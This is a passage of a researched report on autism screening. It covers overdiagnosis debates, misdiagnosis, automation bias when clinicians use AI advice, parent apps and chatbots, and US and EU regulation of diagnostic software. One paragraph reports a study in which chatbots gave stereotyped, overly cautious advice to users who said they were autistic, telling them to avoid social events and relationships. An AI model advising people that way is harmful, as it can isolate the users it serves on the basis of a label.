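Other organisations reached different conclusions from similar evidence. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends screening every toddler, while the UK National Screening Committee does not. To get better evidence, the task force suggested that regions with little screening introduce it at different times, so that researchers could compare the children's schooling, behaviour and IQ at age six.

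The task force's website lists the 2016 statement as being updated, but no new recommendation has replaced it. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes a year and a half of cancelled meetings, firings and staff losses. When the panel met again in November 2026, with eight new members, it took up draft recommendations on cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression.

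### When the diagnosis itself is wrong

An assessment normally corrects a false alarm, but clinicians make mistakes too. In the Canvas Dx trial, two specialists disagreed about 21% of the children. Whenever they disagreed, one of them was wrong, so at least one in ten of their individual judgements was mistaken. This is a rough figure for children who were hard to diagnose, and one specialist worked only from records and a video.

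The number of children who later lose their diagnosis doesn't measure how many were misdiagnosed. According to the task force, treatment and maturation reduce the core difficulties of some autistic children. A child may therefore meet the criteria at two but not at six, and both assessments may be right. The UK committee took its position partly because of doubts about how stable early diagnoses are.

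To tell whether a child has changed or was misdiagnosed, researchers need to go back to the original video and records. They can ask specialists who don't know how the child turned out to judge them again. If these specialists also conclude that the child had autism at two, but a careful assessment at six doesn't find it, the child has probably changed. If they don't see autism in the original video and records, the first diagnosis was probably wrong. The assessment at six also has to check whether the child is coping only because of support at school.

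Suppose that 25 of 100 toddlers diagnosed with autism no longer meet the criteria for autism at age six, and that the second group of specialists would have rejected ten of those 25 diagnoses at the start. Then at most 15 of the children appear to have changed. Without the second group's review, a researcher could have reported all 25 as recoveries or all 25 as errors.

The number of withdrawn diagnoses also leaves out mistakes that nobody ever reviews. Frith (2026), in *Autism spectrum disorder*, warns that a false positive diagnosis can easily become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* similarly argues that an identity based on a wrong diagnosis is hard to revise and can deprive people of effective treatment. A shy teenager wrongly diagnosed with autism, for instance, might never be offered therapy for social anxiety. Neither paper measures how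 often this happens, but the risk is a good reason for clinicians to reconsider a diagnosis that no longer seems to fit.

### Is autism diagnosed too widely?

Autism diagnoses have risen much faster than autistic traits, which seem to be about as common as before. This could mean that doctors used to miss many autistic people, that they now diagnose people who aren't autistic, or both.

Uta Frith, a psychologist at University College London who began studying autism in 1966, thinks clinicians have lowered the threshold for diagnosis too far. Her August 2026 editorial contrasts the rate in the earliest population study, 4 in every 10,000 children in Middlesex, with a recent estimate of one in 57 British schoolchildren. Much of the increase is among people diagnosed after childhood, especially women. In Swedish records, about three boys were diagnosed for every girl before the age of 15, but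 the numbers were nearly equal after that.

Frith suspects that many people diagnosed late have a different condition, perhaps one without a name yet. She cites a genetic study in which late-diagnosed autism overlapped more with ADHD, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than early-diagnosed autism did. According to the study, this overlap isn't simply the result of mental illness added to the kind of autism that doctors recognise early. That supports her view that the two groups differ, but genetic evidence can't show whether people diagnosed late have another condition or another form of autism.

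Her argument about girls is less convincing. She says that if doctors had been overlooking girls, many more should now be getting an early diagnosis, and this hasn't happened. But early diagnoses also wouldn't rise if doctors still overlook young girls, or if the girls' difficulties become obvious only in adolescence.

Frith's argument about masking, the idea that some autistic people hide their traits, is stronger. She argues that if masking can explain a complete absence of symptoms, no observation could rule autism out. A clinician can reduce this problem by asking for evidence from early childhood and from people who know the patient well. Frith wants clinicians to give more weight to careful observation and to look harder for signs against autism.

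Others share her concern without rejecting the wider definition. *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion* accepts that broader diagnosis corrected a failure to recognise autism in women, fluent speakers and adults, but warns that it may now include people with different conditions. In *As definition of autism expands*, Whitehouse, Uljarevic and Trembath (2026) ask whether those with the greatest needs are being forgotten.

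The National Autistic Society's *Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper* (2026) attributes the rise in autism diagnoses to better awareness and understanding. The British charity says that proposed subtypes have no clinical value so far and could lead to stigma or jeopardise people's support. It adds that a team of specialists has to agree on each diagnosis. This protects patients from one clinician's mistake, but the whole team can agree and still be using criteria that are too broad.

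Some of the replies came before the editorial, after Frith made similar arguments in a March interview. In *Why Uta Frith is wrong about girls and autism*, Franklin (2026), an educational psychologist, argued against dismissing the way autism appears in girls. In *Why autism is not a spectrum*, Farahar (2026) agreed with Frith that the spectrum had failed as an idea, but for the opposite reason. In her view, it was never adequate because people always pictured it as a line from mild to severe, which did not describe how a particular autistic person lives.

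The best recent data are in Sadik, Lundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010*, a study of records from 24.5 million adults in the UK and 9.1 million in Sweden. These are the British figures:

| Adults with a first autism diagnosis, UK | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses per 10,000 adults a year | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Earlier record of epilepsy | 10% | 4% |
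| Earlier record of anxiety | 29% | 58% |

Adults newly diagnosed in 2023 were clearly a different group from those diagnosed in 2010, but this doesn't mean the newer diagnoses are wrong. The share with epilepsy fell by more than half, yet the rate of new diagnoses among adults with epilepsy roughly quadrupled because there were over ten times as many diagnoses overall. Similarly, Frith uses a Swedish figure showing that the share of autistic people with an intellectual disability fell from 55.8% in 2001 to 6.7% in 2020. This could simply mean that doctors diagnosed many more people without the disability.

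Doctors may be mistaking social anxiety for autism, or they may have spent years treating autistic people for anxiety without noticing the autism. Sadik and colleagues do not establish which is more common.

Their results also suggest that some groups are still underdiagnosed. In the UK, diagnoses rose faster among white and mixed ethnic groups than among Black and South Asian adults, and in Sweden they rose faster among people with Swedish-born parents. Autism itself seems unlikely to have changed in this way, so doctors are either overlooking people in the other groups or diagnosing too many in the groups where diagnoses rose fastest.

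Overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis can occur together. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 people are autistic and 220 have an autism diagnosis. If 50 of those diagnoses are wrong, only 170 autistic people have been diagnosed and 30 have not. According to Carnall Farrar's *ADHD review interim findings lay bare the complexity of the overdiagnosis debate*, the UK government's independent review found underdiagnosis, misdiagnosis and overdiagnosis in different groups at the same time.

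The review's final report came out in October 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *ADHD and autism at risk of over-diagnosis, says government review* (2026) says that cases now appear to exceed the expected number in some younger age groups. Hits Radio's *ADHD and autism review finds risk of overdiagnosis* reports that the reviewers warned only of an increased risk and wrote that they "cannot conclude that overdiagnosis is occurring at scale". Their caution seems right, because the expected number is an estimate that depends on where researchers set the threshold for a diagnosis.

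Frith's doubts are mainly about adolescents and adults who recognise themselves in questionnaires, the same people who use apps based on the adult AQ-10. Her criticism applies much less to Canvas Dx and EarliPoint, which are for young children.

The review recommends making support depend less on a diagnosis. The Department of Health and Social Care published its proposal for a "needs-led plus diagnosis" system, in which people get help before, during and after an assessment. Autistica, a British research charity, also told the Science Media Centre that support should come earlier and depend on need. Support based on need would make both kinds of screening error less harmful, because a toddler who can't yet talk could start speech therapy whether the program had flagged him, missed him or given no result.

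### How autistic people see the label

Autistic people disagree about what a diagnosis is for and who should decide. Frith writes that many who get one as teenagers or adults describe the effect as overwhelmingly positive, because it explains lifelong struggles and frees them from blaming themselves. She adds that people who diagnose themselves often want a professional to confirm it. A mistaken diagnosis could bring these people relief and still lead to the wrong treatment.

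*Responding to Psychologist Uta Frith* (2026), published by the community website Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, argues instead that the power to name one's experience belongs to the individual alone. It also objects to families spending thousands of dollars on an expert's approval so that schools will include their children. Letting people name their own experience is appealing as a principle about identity, but a health service with limited places still needs some way to decide who gets which kind of help.

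In Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust's *The autism spectrum has not collapsed*, an autistic writer objects to talk of a collapsed spectrum, seeing it as a reaction to a changing conversation. The writer also describes the pleasure autistic people share in patterns and detail. Screening programs rarely measure such strengths. They mostly count what a child fails to do, so the result may give a parent a one-sided picture of the child.

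All of these views are about labels from clinicians or the idea of autism itself, so they are weak evidence of how autistic people would feel about a label from software. Some might welcome a quick result that doesn't depend on one doctor's opinion, and others might object to a program that learned from the experts they distrust. Any study of this would need to include people who speak little or have an intellectual disability, because written accounts usually leave them out.

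Developers could consult autistic people before building anything. Two autistic advisers worked with Sadik and colleagues from before their study began, and helped choose the research questions and interpret the findings. In a screening project, autistic adults and parents could help decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss, since they know better than most engineers how each mistake affects a child and family.

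## Who checks the result before anyone acts on it?

In a clinic, a doctor is supposed to weigh a program's result against everything else she knows about the child, but in experiments clinicians often accepted a computer's mistakes. At home, a parent may get a result from an app or chatbot with nobody to question it. In a school or an overstretched service, the result may determine which children ever see a specialist. American regulators require a clinician to be involved in using the two authorised products, but many consumer apps aren't subject to the same rules.

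### When the doctor sees the program's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in medicine.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, looked for it by asking 21 clinicians and trainees to each read the records of four real children and decide whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, a program called ADIS underlined sentences that matched the DSM-5 criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. Its suggestion was wrong for two of the eight children in the study. The table shows how many decisions were correct.

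| | Still in training | Training completed |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the program | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Program right | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Program wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The trainees were wrong every time the program was, but they made only four such decisions. The two children may also have been hard to judge without the program. One of them, called River in the study, was autistic, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence saying so in the record. Even so, three of the six people who judged River without the program were wrong. When the program suggested that River was not autistic, four of six were wrong.

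Trainees did about as well with no advice as with correct advice, so the results barely support Leroy and colleagues' conclusion that AI support can help inexperienced clinicians. Overall, 57% of decisions were correct with the program and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were somewhat more confident with the program (p = 0.058, just short of significance), and about as confident when the program was wrong as when it was right.

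Researchers have found larger effects in other fields. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
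|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong advice lowered overall accuracy but did not mislead the most experienced doctors. Someone using an autism program in primary care is more likely to resemble the less experienced groups, because specialists do nearly all autism evaluations.

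Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

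### Do explanations help?

ADIS showed its users the sentences behind each suggestion, but the trainees still followed it when it was wrong. This casts doubt on the main argument for readable fuzzy rules, which is that a doctor who can see why a program flagged a child should be better at spotting its mistakes.

The type of explanation seems to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The other groups got GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step explanation.

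| GPT-4's advice | Change in accuracy, compared with working alone | Followed the advice when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | +5.0 points | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step explanations helped the radiologists catch errors, but the last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with those explanations as with a diagnosis alone. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its steps and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant advantage in another analysis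 limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

The list of five did badly, which is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The radiologists may have taken the first item on an orderly list as the answer.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a closer parallel to autism screening, in which clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Wrong predictions led some of them to abandon a correct diagnosis. Highlighting the parts of the face that the AI had used seemed to lower their confidence in wrong predictions, but the study was too small to confirm this. None of these experiments used fuzzy rules, so the value of such rules as a check on the program is still untested.

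### Apps that parents use at home

Parents can already get a screening result without seeing anyone. In August 2025, Neo Sophia (2025) announced Screener, a free app that offers the M-CHAT-R questionnaire with "AI support and instant results at home" in under ten minutes. Neo Sophia correctly calls the questionnaire "clinically validated", but the follow-up interview removes most of its false alarms. An instant positive result without that interview is therefore much less reliable than the validation studies suggest.

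ASDetect, a free app for parents of children aged 11 to 30 months, has a better scientific basis. *Study protocol for an evaluation of ASDetect* explains that its questions come from the Australian SACS checks, in which trained staff observe the child. In the app, parents judge their own child after watching narrated videos that compare autistic and non-autistic children. Most parents in the pilot were already worried, so the pilot's good results are weak evidence of how well the app works for parents who try it out of curiosity.

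Some app makers also sell related products. After taking Whizkid Games' *Autism Self-test*, users can learn about the company's main product, a set of learning games for autistic children. The company benefits if more people think that they or their children are autistic, though this doesn't make the test inaccurate.

Published evidence is scarce. *App Characteristics and Accuracy Metrics of Available Digital Biomarkers for Autism*, a 2023 review, started with 286 studies and regulatory submissions and found four apps that met its criteria, Canvas Dx and three research apps. A University of Sydney team later reviewed 112 digital resources for children with developmental conditions, and 7% of the apps had published evidence that they worked, according to Medical Dialogues' *Only 7 percent of digital tools for child neurodevelopment have scientific evidence*. That review covered more than autism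 screening, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Even a published study may not measure accuracy. *Early Detection of Neurodevelopmental Disorders of Toddlers and Postnatal Depression* followed families who used a general health app, which flagged 39 of 4,242 toddlers (0.9%) as possibly autistic at a median age of 11 months. The paper notes that this rate is close to its estimate of the share of people who are autistic (0.6%). That doesn't show that the app flagged the right children, because picking 39 toddlers at random would give the same rate. Users' high satisfaction with the app doesn't show it either.

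### Asking a chatbot

General chatbots such as ChatGPT were not made for autism screening, but people use them for much the same purpose. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, users described asking ChatGPT whether their experiences were normal or for a diagnosis. The 2026 review *The Parallel Consultation* describes patients who arrive at a psychiatrist's office with a chatbot's diagnosis and a request for a particular drug. The review finds no evidence that chatbots can safely diagnose psychiatric disorders on their own.

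Most research on chatbots and autism has tested whether they get general facts right. For *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026), Nădășan, Păroiu and colleagues questioned the free versions of five chatbots in mid-2025. In English, answers to one broad question about what parents should know scored 6.0 out of 10 for accuracy, while answers to 24 specific questions averaged 8.3. A parent who doesn't know what to ask is therefore likely to get a less accurate answer. English-language websites scored 6.9, but the researchers had collected those pages in 2019.

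In *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers*, Akhund, Alsaleh and colleagues (2026) posed as the parents of a child in Saudi Arabia who might be autistic and asked three chatbots 24 questions. The answers were highly accurate, scoring 2.6 to 3.0 out of 3. The mistakes were mostly about how common autism is in the country, genetic risk and the cost of treatment. The answers did worse on telling parents what to do, scoring 51 to 66% when 80% is acceptable. They were also harder to read than health information for the public should be.

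*Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* summarises a 2024 study by He and colleagues, in which three senior physicians compared answers to 239 real questions that autistic people or their families had sent to a Chinese medical website. They preferred human doctors' answers to those of ChatGPT-4 and ERNIE Bot and rated them as more accurate and useful, though ChatGPT's seemed more empathetic. A chatbot built to answer such questions may do better. In *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, by Brown, Muscat and colleagues (2026), experienced evaluators rated one such chatbot's answers to 400 questions from parents and carers as safe, empathetic and useful. The chatbot also flagged the safeguarding problem in every test question that contained one.

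Newer models would probably score higher than those of 2024 and 2025. But a chatbot can answer questions about autism correctly and still be unable to determine whether a particular child is autistic. It has only the parent's description, and a parent who suspects autism tends to mention the signs that fit. None of these studies compared a chatbot's assessment of a child with a clinician's diagnosis.

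An autism label can also change the advice a chatbot gives. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) analysed 345,000 decisions by six models and found that they gave more cautious advice to users who said they were autistic, telling them to avoid social events, confrontation, new experiences and romantic relationships. The advice reflected a stereotype, although some autistic people may want to skip a noisy party. A shy teenager who wrongly believes she is autistic because of an online test could then get advice that makes her more isolated.

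Conversation software may be safer when a clinician receives the results. *Feasibility and Acceptability of an AI-Driven Conversational Platform* describes a system that takes an adult's developmental history before a referral. The system is still a proof of concept, meant to gather information for an assessment that a person will carry out.

### Schools and waiting lists

A school or health service may use a result to decide who gets an assessment. The developers of CAMI, the program that measures how well a child imitates movements, hope to offer it to clinics, schools and families, according to 6abc's *University of Pennsylvania researchers develop AI tool to help speed autism evaluations* (2026). In a study of 183 children aged 6 to 13, it was 80 to 85% accurate. The researchers see it as one part of a full diagnosis and don't want it to replace doctors.

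Suppose a school tests all its 620 pupils, 20 of whom are autistic, with a program whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. It flags 16 autistic pupils and 120 others. If the school refers all 136, the local clinic gets seven or eight unnecessary referrals for every autistic child it sees. If the school treats a negative result as a reason not to refer, the four missed pupils may wait years, even if a teacher was worried about them.

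Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, American schools can't rely on a screening result, or any other single measure, to decide whether a child has a disability and needs special education. They must use several sources of information. But this protects only children who are evaluated.

### What the American authorisations allow

The FDA authorised Canvas Dx in 2021 and EarliPoint in 2022. The table gives their current terms, from FDA (2025) for Canvas Dx and Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026) for EarliPoint.

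| | Canvas Dx | EarliPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Healthcare providers | Qualified clinicians |
| Ages | 18 to 72 months | 16 to 95 months |
| Which children | Those at risk of developmental delay, because a parent, caregiver or provider is concerned | Those at risk, because a parent, caregiver or provider is concerned |
| Purpose | Aid in diagnosing autism | Aid in diagnosing and assessing autism |
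| Possible results | Positive, negative, indeterminate | Positive, negative, borderline |
| Prescription needed | Yes | Yes |
| Warning | Not a stand-alone diagnostic device | Not a stand-alone diagnostic device |

Neither product is authorised for screening children nobody is worried about, or for giving parents a diagnosis without a clinician. The rules for this type of device require the label to give the sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and to explain how the maker chose the cut-offs, so a doctor can look up how often the result is wrong before using it.

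When FDA announced its decision on Canvas Dx, it listed misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis as the risks. It warned that a wrong result or no result could lead to them, and that a child might then get the wrong treatment or get the right one late. In another notice, FDA tells doctors to use the device together with the patient's history and clinical evidence.

In June 2022, EarliPoint's use was limited to specialised developmental disabilities centres and to children up to 30 months old (Innolitics, 2022). Any qualified clinician can now use it, on children up to almost eight years old. Judging by the mammogram experiment, a less specialised clinician may be more likely to accept a wrong result.

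Under a plan that the FDA approved in 2025, Cognoa may retrain Canvas Dx's model, move its thresholds and add questions to its existing questionnaires without a new application, provided that it tests each change by an agreed procedure. The company did no new clinical trial for that clearance. Such changes could improve the device, but they also mean that a doctor needs to know which version produced the published figures.

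Parents should also check a company's claims about its product's legal status. According to The Transmitter's *Green light for diagnostic autism app raises questions, concerns*, Cognoa announced in 2018 that its app was an FDA Class II diagnostic device, about three years before the agency classified it that way.

### Wellness apps and decision-support software

In the United States, software's legal status depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The FDA does not apply its medical device rules to low-risk products for general wellness, such as apps that encourage exercise or better sleep. An app that claims to diagnose autism doesn't qualify as a wellness product, and the agency's wellness guidance has long used a computer game that claims to diagnose or treat autism as an example.

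Apps that stop short of a diagnosis face less regulation. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise people when to see a doctor. A questionnaire app that tells parents to discuss a high score with their paediatrician probably fits that description, which would explain how such apps can reach the market without proof of accuracy. General chatbots usually aren't regulated as devices because their makers don't market them for diagnosis, even if people ask them for one.

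A separate exemption covers software that supports health professionals' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must show the basis for its recommendations so that professionals don't have to rely mainly on those recommendations. The FDA relaxed its guidance somewhat in January 2026, including for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A program that reads medical notes might qualify for the exemption, but an eye-tracking test could not.

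The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the reasons for a recommendation will do so. The small experiment with ADIS is a reason to doubt this, because people who could have overruled the system did not, even though it displayed the evidence for its suggestions line by line.

### European rules

EU law also goes by the maker's stated purpose, so software meant for diagnosing a medical condition is a medical device. If doctors use its output to make diagnostic decisions, it usually belongs to class IIa or higher, and the maker needs approval from an independent body before selling it. These rules already apply to autism software, whether or not it uses AI.

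The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that use AI and need independent approval, and some systems for schools and public services, such as those that determine what level of education a child can get or whether someone is eligible for healthcare. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, use suitable and representative training data, and make it possible for a person to oversee the system. They also have to help the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias.

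These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as those in education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, a family in the EU relies mainly on medical-device and data-protection law.

The AI Act already bans systems that infer pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, which limits schools' use of programs that read children's facial expressions. Data-protection law also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score. The case was about credit scores, but the same reasoning could apply to a clinic that lets a program's score decide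 who gets an appointment.

### What professional guidance says

NICE's guideline on recognising autism in children and teenagers, which is older than most of these products, says that screening tools can help to organise information but should not be used to make or rule out a diagnosis. A high score may support a referral, although it can have causes other than autism, and a low score doesn't rule autism out. Clinicians who make the diagnosis should not rely on any autism-specific tool alone. Under this advice, a doctor who is worried about a child should refer the child even if a program gives a negative result.

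When patients bring a diagnosis from a chatbot, *The Parallel Consultation* advises psychiatrists to explain how they reach a diagnosis and why. This seems more useful than dismissing the chatbot's answer, since the patient may have told the chatbot about real difficulties that the doctor hasn't heard about.

### Which safeguards have been tested?

Letting the program give an uncertain result is the safeguard with the most data behind it. EarliPoint's makers applied the new borderline category to the children in its two main trials whose diagnosis was certain. The counts below are calculated from figures in the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces.

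| EarliPoint's result | Children | Autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 335 | 272 (81%) |
| Borderline | 136 | 55 (40%) |
| Negative | 341 | 67 (20%) |

The borderline category reduced the number of autistic children with a negative result from 122 to 67. It also gave 81 children who were not autistic a borderline result instead of a correct negative. The 63 false positives stayed the same, because the category covers only scores just on the negative side of the cut-off. A service that closed the case after every negative result would still have turned away 67 autistic children.

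A negative result is also weaker evidence in older children than the summary suggests. Its table lists 0.18 as the factor by which a negative result multiplies the odds of autism in both age groups. The factor calculated from the counts is 0.18 for toddlers but 0.33 for older children, so somebody probably copied the wrong number. These trials measured only how accurate the categories were, not whether doctors investigate further after a borderline result.

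A clinic can also ask doctors to write down their own opinion before they see the program's. The study of genetic syndromes used this order, and wrong predictions still changed some correct answers, so this step isn't enough by itself. But the written opinions let the clinic count how often the program corrected a doctor and how often it misled one.

Canvas Dx reports "Positive for autism" and EarliPoint reports "Consistent with autism", which a parent could easily take for a diagnosis. "Refer for an assessment" would more accurately describe what a screening result means, especially in an app for the general public, where most flagged children would not be autistic. Changing the wording is an easy and sensible precaution, but there is no direct evidence for it because none of the experiments described here compared the two wordings.

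Before relying on a program, a clinic can run it for a while without showing anyone the results, then compare them with its specialists' diagnoses. Automation bias can't affect those diagnoses, because the specialists haven't seen the results. If 40 of the first 50 flagged children turn out to be autistic, the positive predictive value is 80%, but the true figure could be from about 66% to 90%. The clinic should repeat the check when the maker retrains the model or changes a threshold.

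Following up the children who were not flagged is harder, and the best method depends on where the program is used. In a clinic where half the children are autistic, a program of typical published accuracy would miss enough of them that about 13 of every 100 unflagged children would be autistic. Specialists could assess a random sample of 100 unflagged children and expect to find some. In the general population, only about one in 200 unflagged children would be autistic, so the same sample would probably contain none. It makes more sense there to screen children again at a later visit, which caught more of the autistic children in Philadelphia. Parents should also be told not to delay seeking help if they become worried after a negative result.
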